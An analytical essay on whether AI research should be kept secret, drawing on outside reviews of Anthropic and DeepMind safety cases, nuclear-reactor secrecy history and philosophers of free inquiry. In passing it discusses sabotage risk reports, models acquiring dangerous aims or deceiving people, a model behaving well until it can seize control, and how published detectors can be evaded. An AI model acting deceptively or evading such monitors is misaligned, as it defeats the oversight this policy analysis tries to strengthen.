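METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists flaws in the survey. On the crucial question, the most sceptical answer available was that the outcome was unlikely within three months, meaning a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 45%. The heading above the question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have nudged people towards that box. Five of the 16 participants still chose a different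 answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

One of the five had in fact never directly answered the question. METR (2026) treated this as a significant fault in its original review, and expected Anthropic to correct the sentence. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. It considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate.

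The public could have learned some of this from Anthropic's documentation for the model, which disclosed that five people had initially answered differently. METR learned the wording of the questions and what happened with the missing answer from private correspondence. None of this was a method for building AI, so a narrow ban could have allowed researchers to share all of it. A ban on "technical information about AI", as the commenter put it at one point, might have prohibited all of it.

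Other objections did depend on knowing the methods. In a separate report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to have acquired dangerous aims, partly because its training and abilities were very similar to those of its predecessor, Opus 4.5. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) rejects that inference. METR had seen private information about the changes in training and thought they were large enough that the older model's behaviour gave little assurance about the newer one. An outsider could have objected that Anthropic had not proved the similarity, but could not have known how large the changes were.

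Sharing private information also helped Anthropic. The company had scanned its training environments for any that rewarded the model for seeking power. METR at first considered Anthropic's account of this scan seriously incomplete. Anthropic then supplied more results and admitted that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments. Because staff had done a basic check of those by hand, METR downgraded its objection to a minor one. Without this information, METR would have publicly raised a more serious objection than the facts justified.

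Barrett and colleagues show how far reviewers can get with almost no private information. Six of them each spent about a day a week for three months on DeepMind's published safety case, roughly four person-months in all. DeepMind clarified its top claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. They found several serious gaps:

- DeepMind did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold, such as losses above $1 billion.
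- It did not make clear whether "internal" use meant use by DeepMind or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people rely on.
- It offered only a short analogy with human employees to show that people under ordinary supervision cannot cause severe harm.
- Its tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did badly on those particular tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use.

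The reviewers also disputed the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million in 45 minutes after installing bad code. In both cases, one bad change got past the normal controls without any stealth.

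These examples are suggestive, though Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, so they show that controls can fail but not how often a deliberate attempt would succeed. Still, the reviewers needed only DeepMind's paper and some knowledge of other industries to raise the point, and they noticed many of the problems on a first reading.

They mostly lacked information about the company, such as which teams used the model, what tools it had and who supervised it. They spent part of their three months reconstructing this from the outside. Most of this information describes how DeepMind uses a model, so a ban on publishing methods would not have to cover it. DeepMind had left it out even though no such law existed.

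Even a willing reviewer may not get the chance to check a safety case. When Anthropic issued another risk report in August 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, had the power to request an outside review but had not done so. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought it should request one at least the next time.

### A few reviewers with full access or many with little

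METR's few reviewers saw a great deal. Anyone could read DeepMind's paper, but it left out much of what readers needed to check the safety case.

Suppose that a safety case contains one serious flaw, and that each reviewer who has the relevant material has an independent 10% chance of noticing it. Five reviewers with full access would find it 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), and fifty outsiders with full access would find it more than 99% of the time. But if the public material reveals the flaw in only 40% of cases, fifty outsiders who have only that material would find it about 40% of the time. Adding another thousand would barely help, because none of them could see the flaw in the other 60% of cases.

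In general, if *n* reviewers each have a chance *p* of noticing a visible flaw, and the flaw is visible to them in a share *v* of cases, the chance that somebody finds it is

*v*(1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ).

| Reviewers | Share of cases in which they can see the flaw | Chance that somebody finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 with full access | 100% | 41% |
| 10 with full access | 100% | 65% |
| 20 with full access | 100% | 88% |
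| 50 outsiders | 20% | 20% |
| 50 outsiders | 40% | 40% |
| 50 outsiders | 80% | 80% |
| 5 with full access and 50 outsiders | 100% and 40% | 64% |

A large crowd's chance of finding a flaw therefore depends almost entirely on how much the developer publishes. A restriction that reduced the share of visible flaws from 40% to 20% would halve that chance. It would do much less damage if most flaws were in definitions and reasoning, like those Barrett and colleagues found, and much more if most were in the training.

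The figures rest on the overly optimistic assumption that reviewers notice flaws independently of one another. People who have the same education and have read the same papers tend to miss the same things. Suppose instead that any one reviewer has a 19% chance of noticing each flaw in the easier half and a 1% chance of noticing each flaw in the harder half. The average is still 10%. Five reviewers with full access now find 35% of flaws instead of 41%, but fifty find only 70% instead of 99%. If reviewers can find only 40% of the flaws of each kind from the public material, fifty outsiders find 28% of all flaws, which is fewer than the five insiders find.

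When reviewers share blind spots, adding more of them helps less, and variety matters more. Openness tends to bring both numbers and variety. Barrett and colleagues judged DeepMind's case by the standards of car and aircraft safety, and the CrowdStrike example came from outside AI research. Under a clearance system, such people could take part only if the government thought to invite them.

### Cleared experts and embarrassing tests

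A supporter of the restriction could respond to these figures by asking for more cleared reviewers. Twenty would find the flaw 88% of the time if they worked independently, and the public would learn no methods. METR's work gives this reply some support. When it reviewed the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR concluded that the redacted passages had not influenced its judgement much. Its review of the 2025 report also led to improvements before publication. An early draft of that review listed six significant faults and seventeen minor ones, and the published version listed three significant and nine minor ones.

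Much depends on who chooses the experts and what they may say afterwards. Anthropic chose METR, and while METR was reviewing the section on automated research, Anthropic could veto publication entirely. It neither used the veto nor redacted anything, but METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions, because a reviewer who can be vetoed has a reason to be gentle. Governments have relied on experts with security clearances before, for instance to judge the safety of nuclear reactors. Reviewers working for a government would not need the company's goodwill, but they might hesitate to find fault with a system that the same government had already approved.

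METR also published its reasons, down to the wording of the survey question, so other people can judge whether it was too harsh or too lenient. If a secrecy law had allowed METR to publish only a verdict, readers would have learned that the risk was very low but not that Anthropic's evidence didn't show this.

Barrett and colleagues suggest a compromise for material that must stay secret. The developer would state publicly that further evidence exists, explain what part it plays in the argument, and let trusted reviewers see it where possible. Outsiders would then at least know which steps they were taking on trust. In the chain-of-thought example, they would know that somebody had checked the training records, and that the top claim would fail if that person had made a mistake.

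Requiring a company to publish every result gives it a reason to avoid tests that might embarrass it, such as a search for cases in which its model deceives people. The AI Futures Project concedes that its own proposal has this problem and calls the likely outcome "safety theater", in which developers do reassuring research and avoid awkward questions. A developer would risk less by running such tests if only auditors and a few rivals saw the results. Barrett and colleagues worried that their own review could have a similar effect, since a company whose published safety case is harshly criticized may not publish the next one.

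We can use the reviewer figures to estimate how much publication would have to discourage testing before confidential review caught more flaws. Suppose a test exposes a flaw to anyone who studies the results carefully. Somebody almost always notices it if the results are public, compared with 41% of the time if only five cleared reviewers see them. Publication therefore catches more flaws as long as the developer still runs more than about 41% of the tests it would have run in private. With twenty cleared reviewers, that threshold rises to about 88%, so a fairly mild reluctance to test would be enough to make confidential review the better choice.

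Nobody has measured how many tests developers would drop. The danger is smaller where outsiders can use the model, because they can run tests that might embarrass the developer, although they usually cannot see the raw reasoning or try a model before its release. A government could also make certain tests compulsory, so that developers could not skip them to avoid bad results. But it would have to name those tests in advance, so they would cover only the dangers that somebody had already thought of, as METR's questionnaire did.

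## How secrecy affected judgements of nuclear reactor safety

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for judging a dangerous technology when the people who understand it best cannot speak freely. From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to promote the country's new nuclear industry and regulate its safety, while continuing to build nuclear weapons. It therefore had military reasons to hide methods, such as bomb designs, and commercial and political reasons to play down evidence of risk, such as reactor accidents.

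### The accident study that the AEC withheld

In 1957 scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) what would happen if a reactor lost its cooling water and its safety systems failed. Their report, WASH-740, put the worst case at 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of damage, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*. Congress wanted the figures because it was about to pass the Price-Anderson Act, under which the government would insure reactor owners against claims too large for private insurers.

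That law was due to expire in 1967, so in 1964 the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC asked for an update. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) describes the work using the agency's internal records. Some officials expected more reassuring figures after seven more years of experience, but reactors had become larger. Brookhaven modelled one at least five times as powerful as the reactor in the first study, and assumed that its safety equipment failed and its containment building had a large hole. Under these assumptions, an accident could contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania and cause $17 billion of damage. One estimate reached 45,000 deaths, but Brookhaven soon dropped casualty figures because they were so uncertain and would cause alarm.

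The AEC wanted to set these consequences beside a low probability, and hired the Planning Research Corporation to find one. From 1,500 reactor-years of operation, the company was 95% confident that the chance of a catastrophe was at most 1 in 500 per reactor per year. That is about the most that a clean record of this length can show. If the true chance were 1 in 500, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in 1,500 reactor-years would be

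(1 − 1/500)¹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

Wellock (2021) reports in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that a second estimate, based partly on expert judgement, ranged from 1 in 100 million down to 1 in 10 quadrillion. If an accident killed 45,000 people, a chance of 1 in 500 would mean 90 expected deaths a year for each reactor, while 1 in 100 million would mean one expected death every 2,200 years. The AEC's best reason for holding the study back was that it had no reliable probability to publish with the worst case, and the public would have learned little about the risk from the worst case alone.

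The AEC's other reasons were political. It needed accident estimates that were frightening enough to justify the insurance law but reassuring enough to win acceptance for new reactors. It showed the drafts to an industry committee, whose members asked it to publish no more than a few bland phrases. John Palfrey, one of the five commissioners, objected that the AEC was in effect calling the risk small enough for a city to bear but too large for the companies that built and ran the reactors.

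Palfrey lost the argument and went along with the others. In June 1965 the AEC sent Congress a two-page letter saying that a major accident had become less likely but could do more damage than the 1957 report had shown. The letter gave no figures. Another commissioner persuaded the trade journal *Nucleonics* not to report on the study. When David Pesonen, who had campaigned against a proposed reactor in California, asked for a copy, Palfrey replied that "no new report is in existence or contemplated". Pesonen did not believe him and accused the AEC of suppression in *The Nation*.

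The agency also reached an understanding with the coal industry's lobbyists, who feared competition from nuclear power. The lobbyists would stop attacking reactors as unsafe and the AEC would stop attacking coal plants for polluting the air, so the public would hear less about both dangers.

Walker does not think engineers lost any vital insight, since the update mostly confirmed that a bigger reactor could have a worse accident. But voters lost the $17 billion estimate. Congress extended the insurance law for ten years without seeing that figure, although the law covered only $560 million per accident. Still, anyone who had read the 1957 report already knew that the worst accident could cost more than twelve times that amount.

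The AEC continued to refuse requests for the drafts, including one from Senator Mike Gravel, but promised him a new study. The drafts came out in 1973, after the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the AEC, filed a Freedom of Information Act request, according to the anti-nuclear group WISE. The new study, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, was the first to calculate accident probabilities from the failure rates of a reactor's parts. Its summary concluded that accidents would do less harm than people believed from earlier studies, which had "deliberately maximized" their estimates (NRC, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975). Outside critics found so many faults in the new study that the NRC partly rejected it in 1979. Wellock nevertheless credits it with identifying the weaknesses behind that year's accident at Three Mile Island,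 so publishing a warning had not been enough to make anyone act on it.

### The dispute over emergency cooling

A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because radioactive material in the fuel keeps decaying. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to replace it before the fuel melts. Until 1966, the AEC counted on the containment building to hold in the radioactivity if that system failed. Its experts then realised that the molten core of a large reactor might break through the building, which made emergency cooling the main protection. According to the NRC, American utilities ordered 51 reactors in 1966 and 1967, many of them several times larger than any that had yet run.

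In late 1970, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model reactor. They heated an artificial core electrically, let the water escape through a break and injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure blocked the coolant, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The model was crude. Its core was nine inches long, compared with twelve feet in a power reactor, and it had one cooling loop instead of the two to four in a commercial plant, so the coolant had fewer ways in. But nobody had predicted the result, and that cast doubt on the calculations the AEC used to judge real designs.

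Manufacturers maintained that the metal tubes that hold the fuel would survive up to 2,700°F. Scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that the tubes turned brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, or thirty-five minutes at 1,950°F. The tubes also swelled far more than industry tests had indicated, which could block the flow of water.

Harold Price, the AEC's director of regulation, wanted no public discussion until a task force had reported to him. The agency did not tell the congressional committee that oversaw it, although the law required it to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". The AEC's reactor development division, which paid for the experiments, had also forbidden safety researchers to deal directly with the regulatory staff. Stephen Hanauer, who led the task force, asked "Where else are we in trouble and don't know it?" after learning in a meeting that the Idaho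 laboratory had taken the test model apart and was about to lay off eight of the twelve researchers on the supporting work.

The problem stayed secret for about six months. Two members of the congressional committee heard of it on a visit to Idaho, and on 26 May 1971 *The Washington Post* reported it on its front page. The AEC's chairman then asked the White House budget office to restore money for safety research, and got $2 million.

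In June the AEC issued interim rules that required reactor owners to assume the first rush of emergency coolant would miss the core, and to show that the fuel tubes would still stay below 2,300°F. Some owners would have to cut power, by an estimated 7% or 8% at two reactors in Florida. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, privately told the AEC that his staff doubted the limit was low enough. The Union of Concerned Scientists argued publicly that emergency cooling was likely to fail. In December a licensing board refused to approve a reactor near New York City because the board did not know enough about the cooling system.

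The AEC opened a national hearing on the rules in January 1972. Ford and Kendall (1974), who took part for the Union of Concerned Scientists, describe an uneven contest. AEC employees sat as the judges. The participants included the agency's staff, the four reactor manufacturers, eighteen utilities and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups, with the Union as its technical adviser. But the coalition could question witnesses, and when questioned, scientists from the national laboratories voiced doubts that they had previously raised only in private. Wellock reports that opponents also accused the AEC of stifling one of its own staff who disagreed with the official position. The sessions ran on and off until July 1973. That December the AEC adopted permanent rules, which lowered the temperature limit to 2,200°F.

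No reactor had an accident because of the six months' silence, and Walker notes that engineers eventually resolved the doubts about emergency cooling. The silence mainly damaged the AEC's credibility, which it then needed to explain why the Idaho model was a poor guide to a real reactor. Walker also faults the public debate that followed. Critics emphasized the failed tests and neglected successful ones, so people who relied on the critics also got selective evidence.

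### What Chernobyl's operators did not know

The Soviet case had far worse consequences. The main source is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), often called INSAG-7 after the international safety advisory group that wrote it for the International Atomic Energy Agency. It includes a highly critical report by a Soviet commission.

Chernobyl's reactors were of a Soviet type called the RBMK, which had two dangerous features. First, in some conditions, the chain reaction sped up when more of the cooling water turned to steam, which boiled still more water. Second, the control rods, which operators lower into the core to slow the reaction, each had a length of graphite below the absorbing part. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water does. When a rod was fully raised, 1.25 metres of water lay beneath the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out and the reaction in the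 lower part of the core briefly sped up, so an emergency shutdown could begin by raising the power.

Soviet specialists had evidence of both problems years before the disaster:

- In November 1975 an RBMK near Leningrad had an accident that released radioactivity. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in one fuel channel. The Soviet commission found this unconvincing, because the experts who examined the matter in 1976 called for better analysis of the steam effect and a faster shutdown system. Nobody told the people running other RBMKs the real causes.
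- In late 1983 tests at the new Ignalina plant in Lithuania revealed the fault in the rods, and so did tests on Chernobyl's own fourth reactor. The chief designer informed the other plants and promised changes. He also recommended a limit on how many rods operators could raise fully. The changes did not come, and the limit never reached the operating instructions. Many people apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise.

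On 26 April 1986, during a test at low power, the operators of Chernobyl's fourth reactor had raised nearly all the control rods. They knew a rule set how much control capacity to keep in the core, but thought its purpose was to spread the power evenly. They did not know that breaking it made the effect of steam on the reactor's power much stronger. The equipment that calculated the remaining control capacity stood fifty metres from the controls and took ten to fifteen minutes to produce a figure, and no alarm sounded when the capacity fell too low. When the shutdown began, the rods needed eighteen seconds to go all the way in, and the reactor exploded before they were fully inserted.

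At a meeting in Vienna that August, Soviet scientists blamed the operators and did not mention the rods. The IAEA's group accepted this explanation in its first report, and nuclear professionals in the West repeated it, according to Nuclear Engineering International. But the Soviet scientists had also released partial data on the state of the reactor. Some foreign analysts could not reproduce the surge in power using these data, so they looked for another cause and proposed the rod effect. Soviet experts confirmed it in 1987. Soviet institutions had known about the fault for more than two years without correcting it.

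In 1992 the IAEA group shifted much of the blame for the Chernobyl accident from the operators to the reactor's design and weak regulation. Several of the operators' supposed violations had not broken any rule. The group thought the control rods had probably been decisive, though it could not be certain what started the power surge. It still judged the operators harshly for changing the test during it. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, who had his own reputation to defend, disputed parts of even this revised account in Nuclear Engineering International.

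It is hard to say how much of this was due to secrecy. The group lists poor exchange of safety information among the causes, alongside bad design, inadequate analysis and pressure to produce electricity. The Leningrad accident is the clearer example, because the plants received a false or incomplete explanation. The warning about the rods did reach people with the authority to act on it, and they did nothing. However, it circulated only among institutions that would have had to admit a mistake or lose output. An independent regulator, or a foreign engineer with no stake in the design, might have pressed for the repair. The designers announced their main safety improvements less than six weeks after the Chernobyl accident.

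### Secrecy about weapons

Someone who favours restricting AI research could accept all of this and still defend nuclear secrecy, because its main purpose was to stop other countries from building the bomb. Historians disagree about how well it did that.

The dispute began in August 1945, when the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had built the bomb. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes the argument that followed. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought the valuable secrets were the most technical ones, which the report left out. His critics replied that a general outline would save the Soviet Union time by showing which approaches worked. The historian Michael Gordin considers the critics "more right than wrong". Soviet engineers used the report as a checklist of problems to solve and as a textbook for thousands of new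 staff. This supports the case for a broad restriction on AI research, because it suggests that even a summary can speed up a competitor.

Soviet spies also passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material, including the design of the plutonium bomb, which came from two separate sources. According to the same essay, the Soviet Union could have built a bomb within a few years without the spies' help. Better secrecy might therefore have delayed a large and determined rival by a few years at most, although even a small delay could have mattered strategically, according to the essay. The Soviet case is a poor guide to how secrecy affected smaller countries with fewer scientists and no spies in the project.

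The essay also shows how controls on information and on materials can support each other. The Western allies had bought most of the world's high-grade uranium ore, which made the simplest kind of bomb slow and expensive for the Soviet Union to build. The stolen plutonium design gave the Soviets a way round the shortage. The LessWrong commenter feared that published algorithms would let people get round limits on data centres in the same way.

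Keeping bomb-making knowledge secret did not require silence about reactor accidents, because a casualty estimate or the results of a failed cooling test would not have helped anyone build a bomb. The officials in Walker's account did not claim otherwise. They worried about public opinion, the insurance law and the coal lobby. Wellock writes that the update to WASH-740 was unpublished but "not secret".

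Weapons secrecy may still have influenced how these institutions behaved. According to the NRC, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a near monopoly on the technology and stressed the need for secrecy. The Act's limits on speech later led to a court case over a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb. The Soviet ministry that investigated the Leningrad accident also made nuclear weapons. But these histories do not record how often officials used weapons classification to hide reactor safety data, and none of the cases here is a clear example. Even without weapons secrecy, the AEC's stake in the industry's growth was reason enough to withhold the information.

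### How far the comparison holds

Officials could easily have distinguished a bomb design from a reactor safety test. Safety and capability research are harder to separate in AI because they overlap, so a ban on publishing AI methods would probably hide more evidence of risk than the ban on publishing bomb designs did. But outsiders can experiment on any AI model they can use, while the citizens' groups of 1972 had no reactor to test and depended on the laboratories for data.

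The accident at Leningrad and the tests in Idaho and at Ignalina also gave warning of reactor problems before anyone died of them, and engineers could have fixed the RBMK in time. AI systems have minor accidents too, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. But a model that behaved well until it could seize control might give no such warning. The public would then depend even more on what researchers had found inside the model. The same possibility strengthens the case for delay, since people might not survive the first disaster to learn from it.

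Even in nuclear power, experience could not settle questions about very rare accidents. By the calculation that gave 1 in 500, it would take about three million reactor-years without a catastrophe to show that the chance of one is below one in a million per reactor per year. That is three thousand years of running a thousand reactors. Experts had to rely on argument instead, and their estimates varied enormously. Wellock recounts a dispute in the late 1960s and after over how often a reactor would fail to shut down after a routine fault. General Electric, which sold reactors, put the odds at less than 1 in 400 trillion. Other experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put them between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. Hanauer called the company's figure "nonsense". An AI developer's estimate of the chance that its model will escape could be just as wrong, and experience would not correct it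 in time.

Commercial interests affected disclosure in both fields, but the LessWrong commenter would give control to governments rather than companies. The AEC was a government agency, and its commissioners knew that the public might object to what they were withholding. In the cooling dispute, judgements of reactor safety improved after people outside the AEC and the industry won the right to question the AEC's scientists. The commenter's rules would limit such a hearing to people with a security clearance, which would probably exclude most of the sixty citizens' groups.

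## The general case against restricting researchers' speech

The author who answered the LessWrong commenter called restricting speech generally bad "for the usual reasons" but did not list them. Philosophers developed most of these reasons in disputes about religion and politics, long before anyone could write a training algorithm that might be dangerous. Some of the reasons apply fully to AI research, while others hardly apply.

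### Mill on opinions and poisons

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody may silence an opinion, even if only one person holds it. The opinion may be true, and a censor who suppresses it as false assumes that they cannot be wrong. Even a false opinion often contains a part of the truth that the accepted view lacks. And if nobody may challenge an accepted belief, people forget the reasons for it and eventually forget what it means.

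Mill considered the objection that governments act on uncertain judgements all the time, for instance when they raise taxes or go to war. He replied that a government may act on a belief that everyone has been free to challenge and nobody has refuted. If it forbids people to challenge the belief, it loses its grounds for being confident in it.

This reply applies to evidence about AI risk. A government that restricts AI research believes the research is very dangerous. If it also stops researchers from publishing what they learn about the danger, it will keep that belief whether or not it is true. The same goes for the commenter's 98% estimate of the chance of disaster.

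Mill's argument applies less well to methods. A censor who hides a training algorithm does so because it works, not because they think it is false. Mill did discuss people who would suppress an opinion as harmful rather than false, and he answered that whether an opinion is harmful is also a matter of opinion, which people need to be free to dispute. A government could partly meet this demand by allowing open debate about which kinds of algorithm are dangerous. But a researcher who thought officials had misjudged a particular algorithm could not explain why without describing it.

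The point about partial truths depends on having informed opponents, but not always a large public. For example, METR and Anthropic each knew part of the truth about Anthropic's scan of its training environments, and they combined what they knew in private.

Mill's argument about forgotten reasons should worry anyone who wants a long halt to AI development. He wrote that a truth nobody discusses becomes "a dead dogma, not a living truth". He added that censors can seldom shut out discussion completely, and that people who never learned the reasons for a belief give it up easily when an objection gets through. A ban on AI development would have to survive several elections and a well-funded campaign to lift it. Voters who knew only that experts had once called AI dangerous could say little to defend the ban.

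Mill thought the state could punish speech that incites harm. In *On Liberty*, he wrote that a newspaper should be free to print that grain merchants starve the poor, but that the state could punish someone for saying so to an angry mob outside a merchant's house. By this test, Jacob Coxon was free to accuse AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Publishing a training recipe doesn't incite anyone, so the test doesn't settle whether a researcher may do it.

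The closest case to a recipe in *On Liberty* is the sale of poison. Mill would have banned poisons if people used them only for murder. Since they also have honest uses, he proposed that sellers label them and record each buyer's name and address, the quantity, and the stated purpose. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale because it would cost honest buyers too much and sometimes prevent them from buying at all. Most AI methods also have honest uses, and the commenter's security clearance would work like the doctor's certificate.

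But Mill's register deters poisoners because the police can trace them afterwards. It would not deter a researcher who causes a catastrophe by mistake, and it would be useless if nobody survived to investigate. A reader can also pass an algorithm on to any number of people, whereas a dose of poison works once. So someone who accepts Mill's reasoning about poisons could still favour tighter control over a few exceptionally dangerous methods.

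### Merton on shared knowledge

An argument from sociology covers methods more directly. In *The Normative Structure of Science*, Merton (1942) described a norm among scientists, which he called "communism", that discoveries belong to the whole community and the discoverer keeps only the credit. Secrecy breaks this norm. Merton's example is Henry Cavendish, who kept important discoveries to himself. Later admirers thought him a genius but rather selfish.

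Merton also thought openness helps keep scientists honest. He believed fraud was rare in science, probably because other experts could check the results, as he saw no good evidence that scientists were unusually virtuous. Where such checking fails, he expected people to abuse the authority of science, because the public often cannot tell real expertise from fake. Experts usually need to know how someone got a result before they can check it. For example, they cannot tell whether a model's innocent-looking reasoning is reassuring unless they know how the developer trained it.

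A supporter of restrictions could point out that Merton relied on qualified colleagues to do the checking, and that cleared researchers could check one another. This answer is weak because of how a government would choose the cleared researchers. Merton also held that science should be open to anyone competent, whereas the commenter would clear only people who lead stable lives, could not easily be blackmailed and are not political extremists. Officials would decide who counts as an extremist, and could include critics of the government's AI programme. Merton had seen regimes exclude scientists as enemies of the state.

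The norm of sharing is a weaker objection to slowing AI down than it looks. Merton defended the norm partly because it helps knowledge grow, and the commenter wants knowledge of AI methods to grow more slowly. Frontier developers have also largely abandoned the norm. It is still a good reason to publish whatever experts need to check a claim that a system is safe.

### Censors, fear and widening rules

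Mill thought earlier writers had already shown why a government whose interests differ from the people's should not control what the people hear. Later, for example, the Atomic Energy Commission promoted reactors while withholding its $17 billion accident estimate. Under the commenter's scheme, the American and Chinese governments would judge the dangers of models they also had military and commercial uses for. This is a reason to distrust them with any kind of restriction, because an official can call an embarrassing test result a secret method.

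The chilling effect arises because researchers risk punishment for speaking while the public gets most of the benefit. Suppose a researcher is 98% sure that a paper on deceptive models is legal, but would face ten years in prison if it isn't. The expected penalty is 2% of ten years, or about ten weeks in prison, which few people would accept for one paper. When fear stops researchers from sharing methods, the commenter gets what they wanted. But it does harm when it also stops them from publishing lawful evidence and warnings, and a vaguer law makes this more likely.

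Restrictions also tend to grow, as the commenter's proposal did during the exchange. Mill saw that rules meant to prevent crime tend to grow because officials can truthfully say that almost any freedom makes some crime easier. Officials would rarely lack reasons to restrict what AI researchers say. Publishing a test for deception shows engineers what a deceptive model would have to get past, and warning that a project is close to success reveals to competitors that its approach works.

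The philosopher Philip Kitcher, in *Constraints on Free Inquiry* (2001), answers that a society can limit its restrictions to clear cases and allow free inquiry wherever there is doubt. But he accepts that such a policy might decay if clear cases were hard to tell from unclear ones. This worry is more serious for AI than for the examples Kitcher had in mind, because safety and capability research overlap so much that many AI papers would be unclear cases.

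| Argument | Warnings | Risk evidence | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| The censor may be wrong | Applies | Applies | Applies to whether the method is dangerous |
| Partial truths need opponents | Applies | Applies | Applies weakly |
| Unchallenged beliefs decay | Applies | Applies | Barely applies |
| Experts need to check each other | Barely applies | Applies | Applies if a safety claim depends on the method |
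| The censor has its own interests | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Fear silences lawful speech | Applies | Applies | Partly serves the commenter's aim |
| Restrictions widen | At risk later | At risk early | Usually where the restriction starts |

### When true information does harm

Mill's case for debate assumes that the main danger is error. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the title phrase for a different danger, the risks that arise from spreading true information. Debate can expose a false theory, but it cannot make a correct recipe for a deadly virus any safer. The information doesn't have to be detailed, either. Critics of the Smyth Report argued that even a general outline would help Soviet engineers.

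In his later paper on openness in AI, Bostrom distinguishes between kinds of openness. He worries most about developers sharing source code and scientific methods, because this makes the race between them closer and makes it harder for the leader to pause for safety work or to use a safe version that runs more slowly. He also expects safety researchers to share most of their work anyway, so extra openness would speed up capability research more than safety research.

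Yet he suggests that outsiders might help safety research more than capability research. Developers soon find out whether a system works but get much less feedback on whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety. He calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", as long as it does not reveal too much else, and wants developers to share information about risks. So although he introduced the idea of information hazards, he supports publishing much of what the AI Futures Project wants the public to see. But it is hard to avoid revealing too much else when a safety claim depends on how the developer trained the model.

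Bostrom also wrote in 2016 that openness would do less harm early on, because other people would learn the methods anyway before AI became dangerous. The AI Futures Project now expects superintelligence around 2030 if governments do nothing, and on that forecast the early period is mostly over.

Kitcher defends a limit on inquiry itself. He considers research into whether members of a disadvantaged group are naturally less suited to certain jobs, and argues that scientists should not pursue it under these conditions:

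1. Evidence that seemed to support the idea would revive old prejudices, while evidence against it would hardly reduce them.
2. The revived prejudice would make the group's lives worse, and the opposite result would bring them no notable benefit.
3. People tend to overrate the evidence for the idea.
4. The evidence will probably be inconclusive, so that a careful judge would put the idea's probability at about 50%.
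5. Most people would treat that same evidence as close to proof.

The research can then be expected to harm the group, whether or not the idea is true. Someone could adapt this argument to AI by replacing the idea with "this model is safe". Companies and officials would like to believe that, and might release a model when a careful judge would say the evidence leaves even odds that it is safe. But the second condition fails, because evidence that a model is dangerous can lead its developer to repair or withdraw it. Even if all five conditions held, they would be a reason to avoid weak research that sounds reassuring, not to hide alarming results.

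Other philosophers dispute Kitcher's original argument. *Two Millian Arguments* draws on Helen Longino, who held that scientists can overcome a shared bias if they are free to criticise one another's assumptions. *Contemporary Nativism, Scientific Texture, and the Moral Limits of Free Inquiry* (2022) finds some of Kitcher's main premises unconvincing. *The Ethics of Inquiry and Engagement* presents Kitcher's conclusion as a duty of researchers to refrain from certain work, but imprisoning those who breach it would need a further argument.

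### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because people might use it to mass-produce fake news. Critics replied, using arguments from computer security, that attackers would build such a model anyway and that defenders needed to study it. Two master's students at Brown University recreated the model, partly to show how easy this was.

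Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, worked out when those arguments hold. For attackers, two things matter:

- **Whether they would get the knowledge anyway.** They might discover it themselves or learn it from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe would not let researchers excuse publication on the grounds that another laboratory will soon publish the same thing. Researchers should instead ask what they would want the whole field to do.
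- **Whether they can use it.** This depends on whether they read research, how much else they would need, and whether they can turn defensive knowledge into an attack. For example, a description of a detector may help someone evade it.

Publication therefore matters most to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use an idea but not to discover it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a leading laboratory has a 95% chance of being able to use a method and a 90% chance of discovering it unaided. Publication raises its chance of using the method by about 10 percentage points (0.95 × 0.1). For a competent smaller group, with chances of 70% and 10%, the increase is 63 points. For a hobbyist with a 5% chance of being able to use it and no chance of discovering it, the increase is 5 points.

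The same questions apply to defenders, along with three more: how many more people will look for a solution once they know of the problem, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. The answers differ greatly between fields.

| Published knowledge | Available defence | Difficulty of spreading it |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a program | A patch, often within weeks | Low, since many programs update automatically |
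| How to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key | Giving up master keys | High, because someone has to change the locks |
| How to enrich uranium for a bomb | Almost none | Of little importance, as the defence barely exists |
| How to imitate a person's voice | Automated detection, in some cases | High, because it may mean monitoring people's calls |

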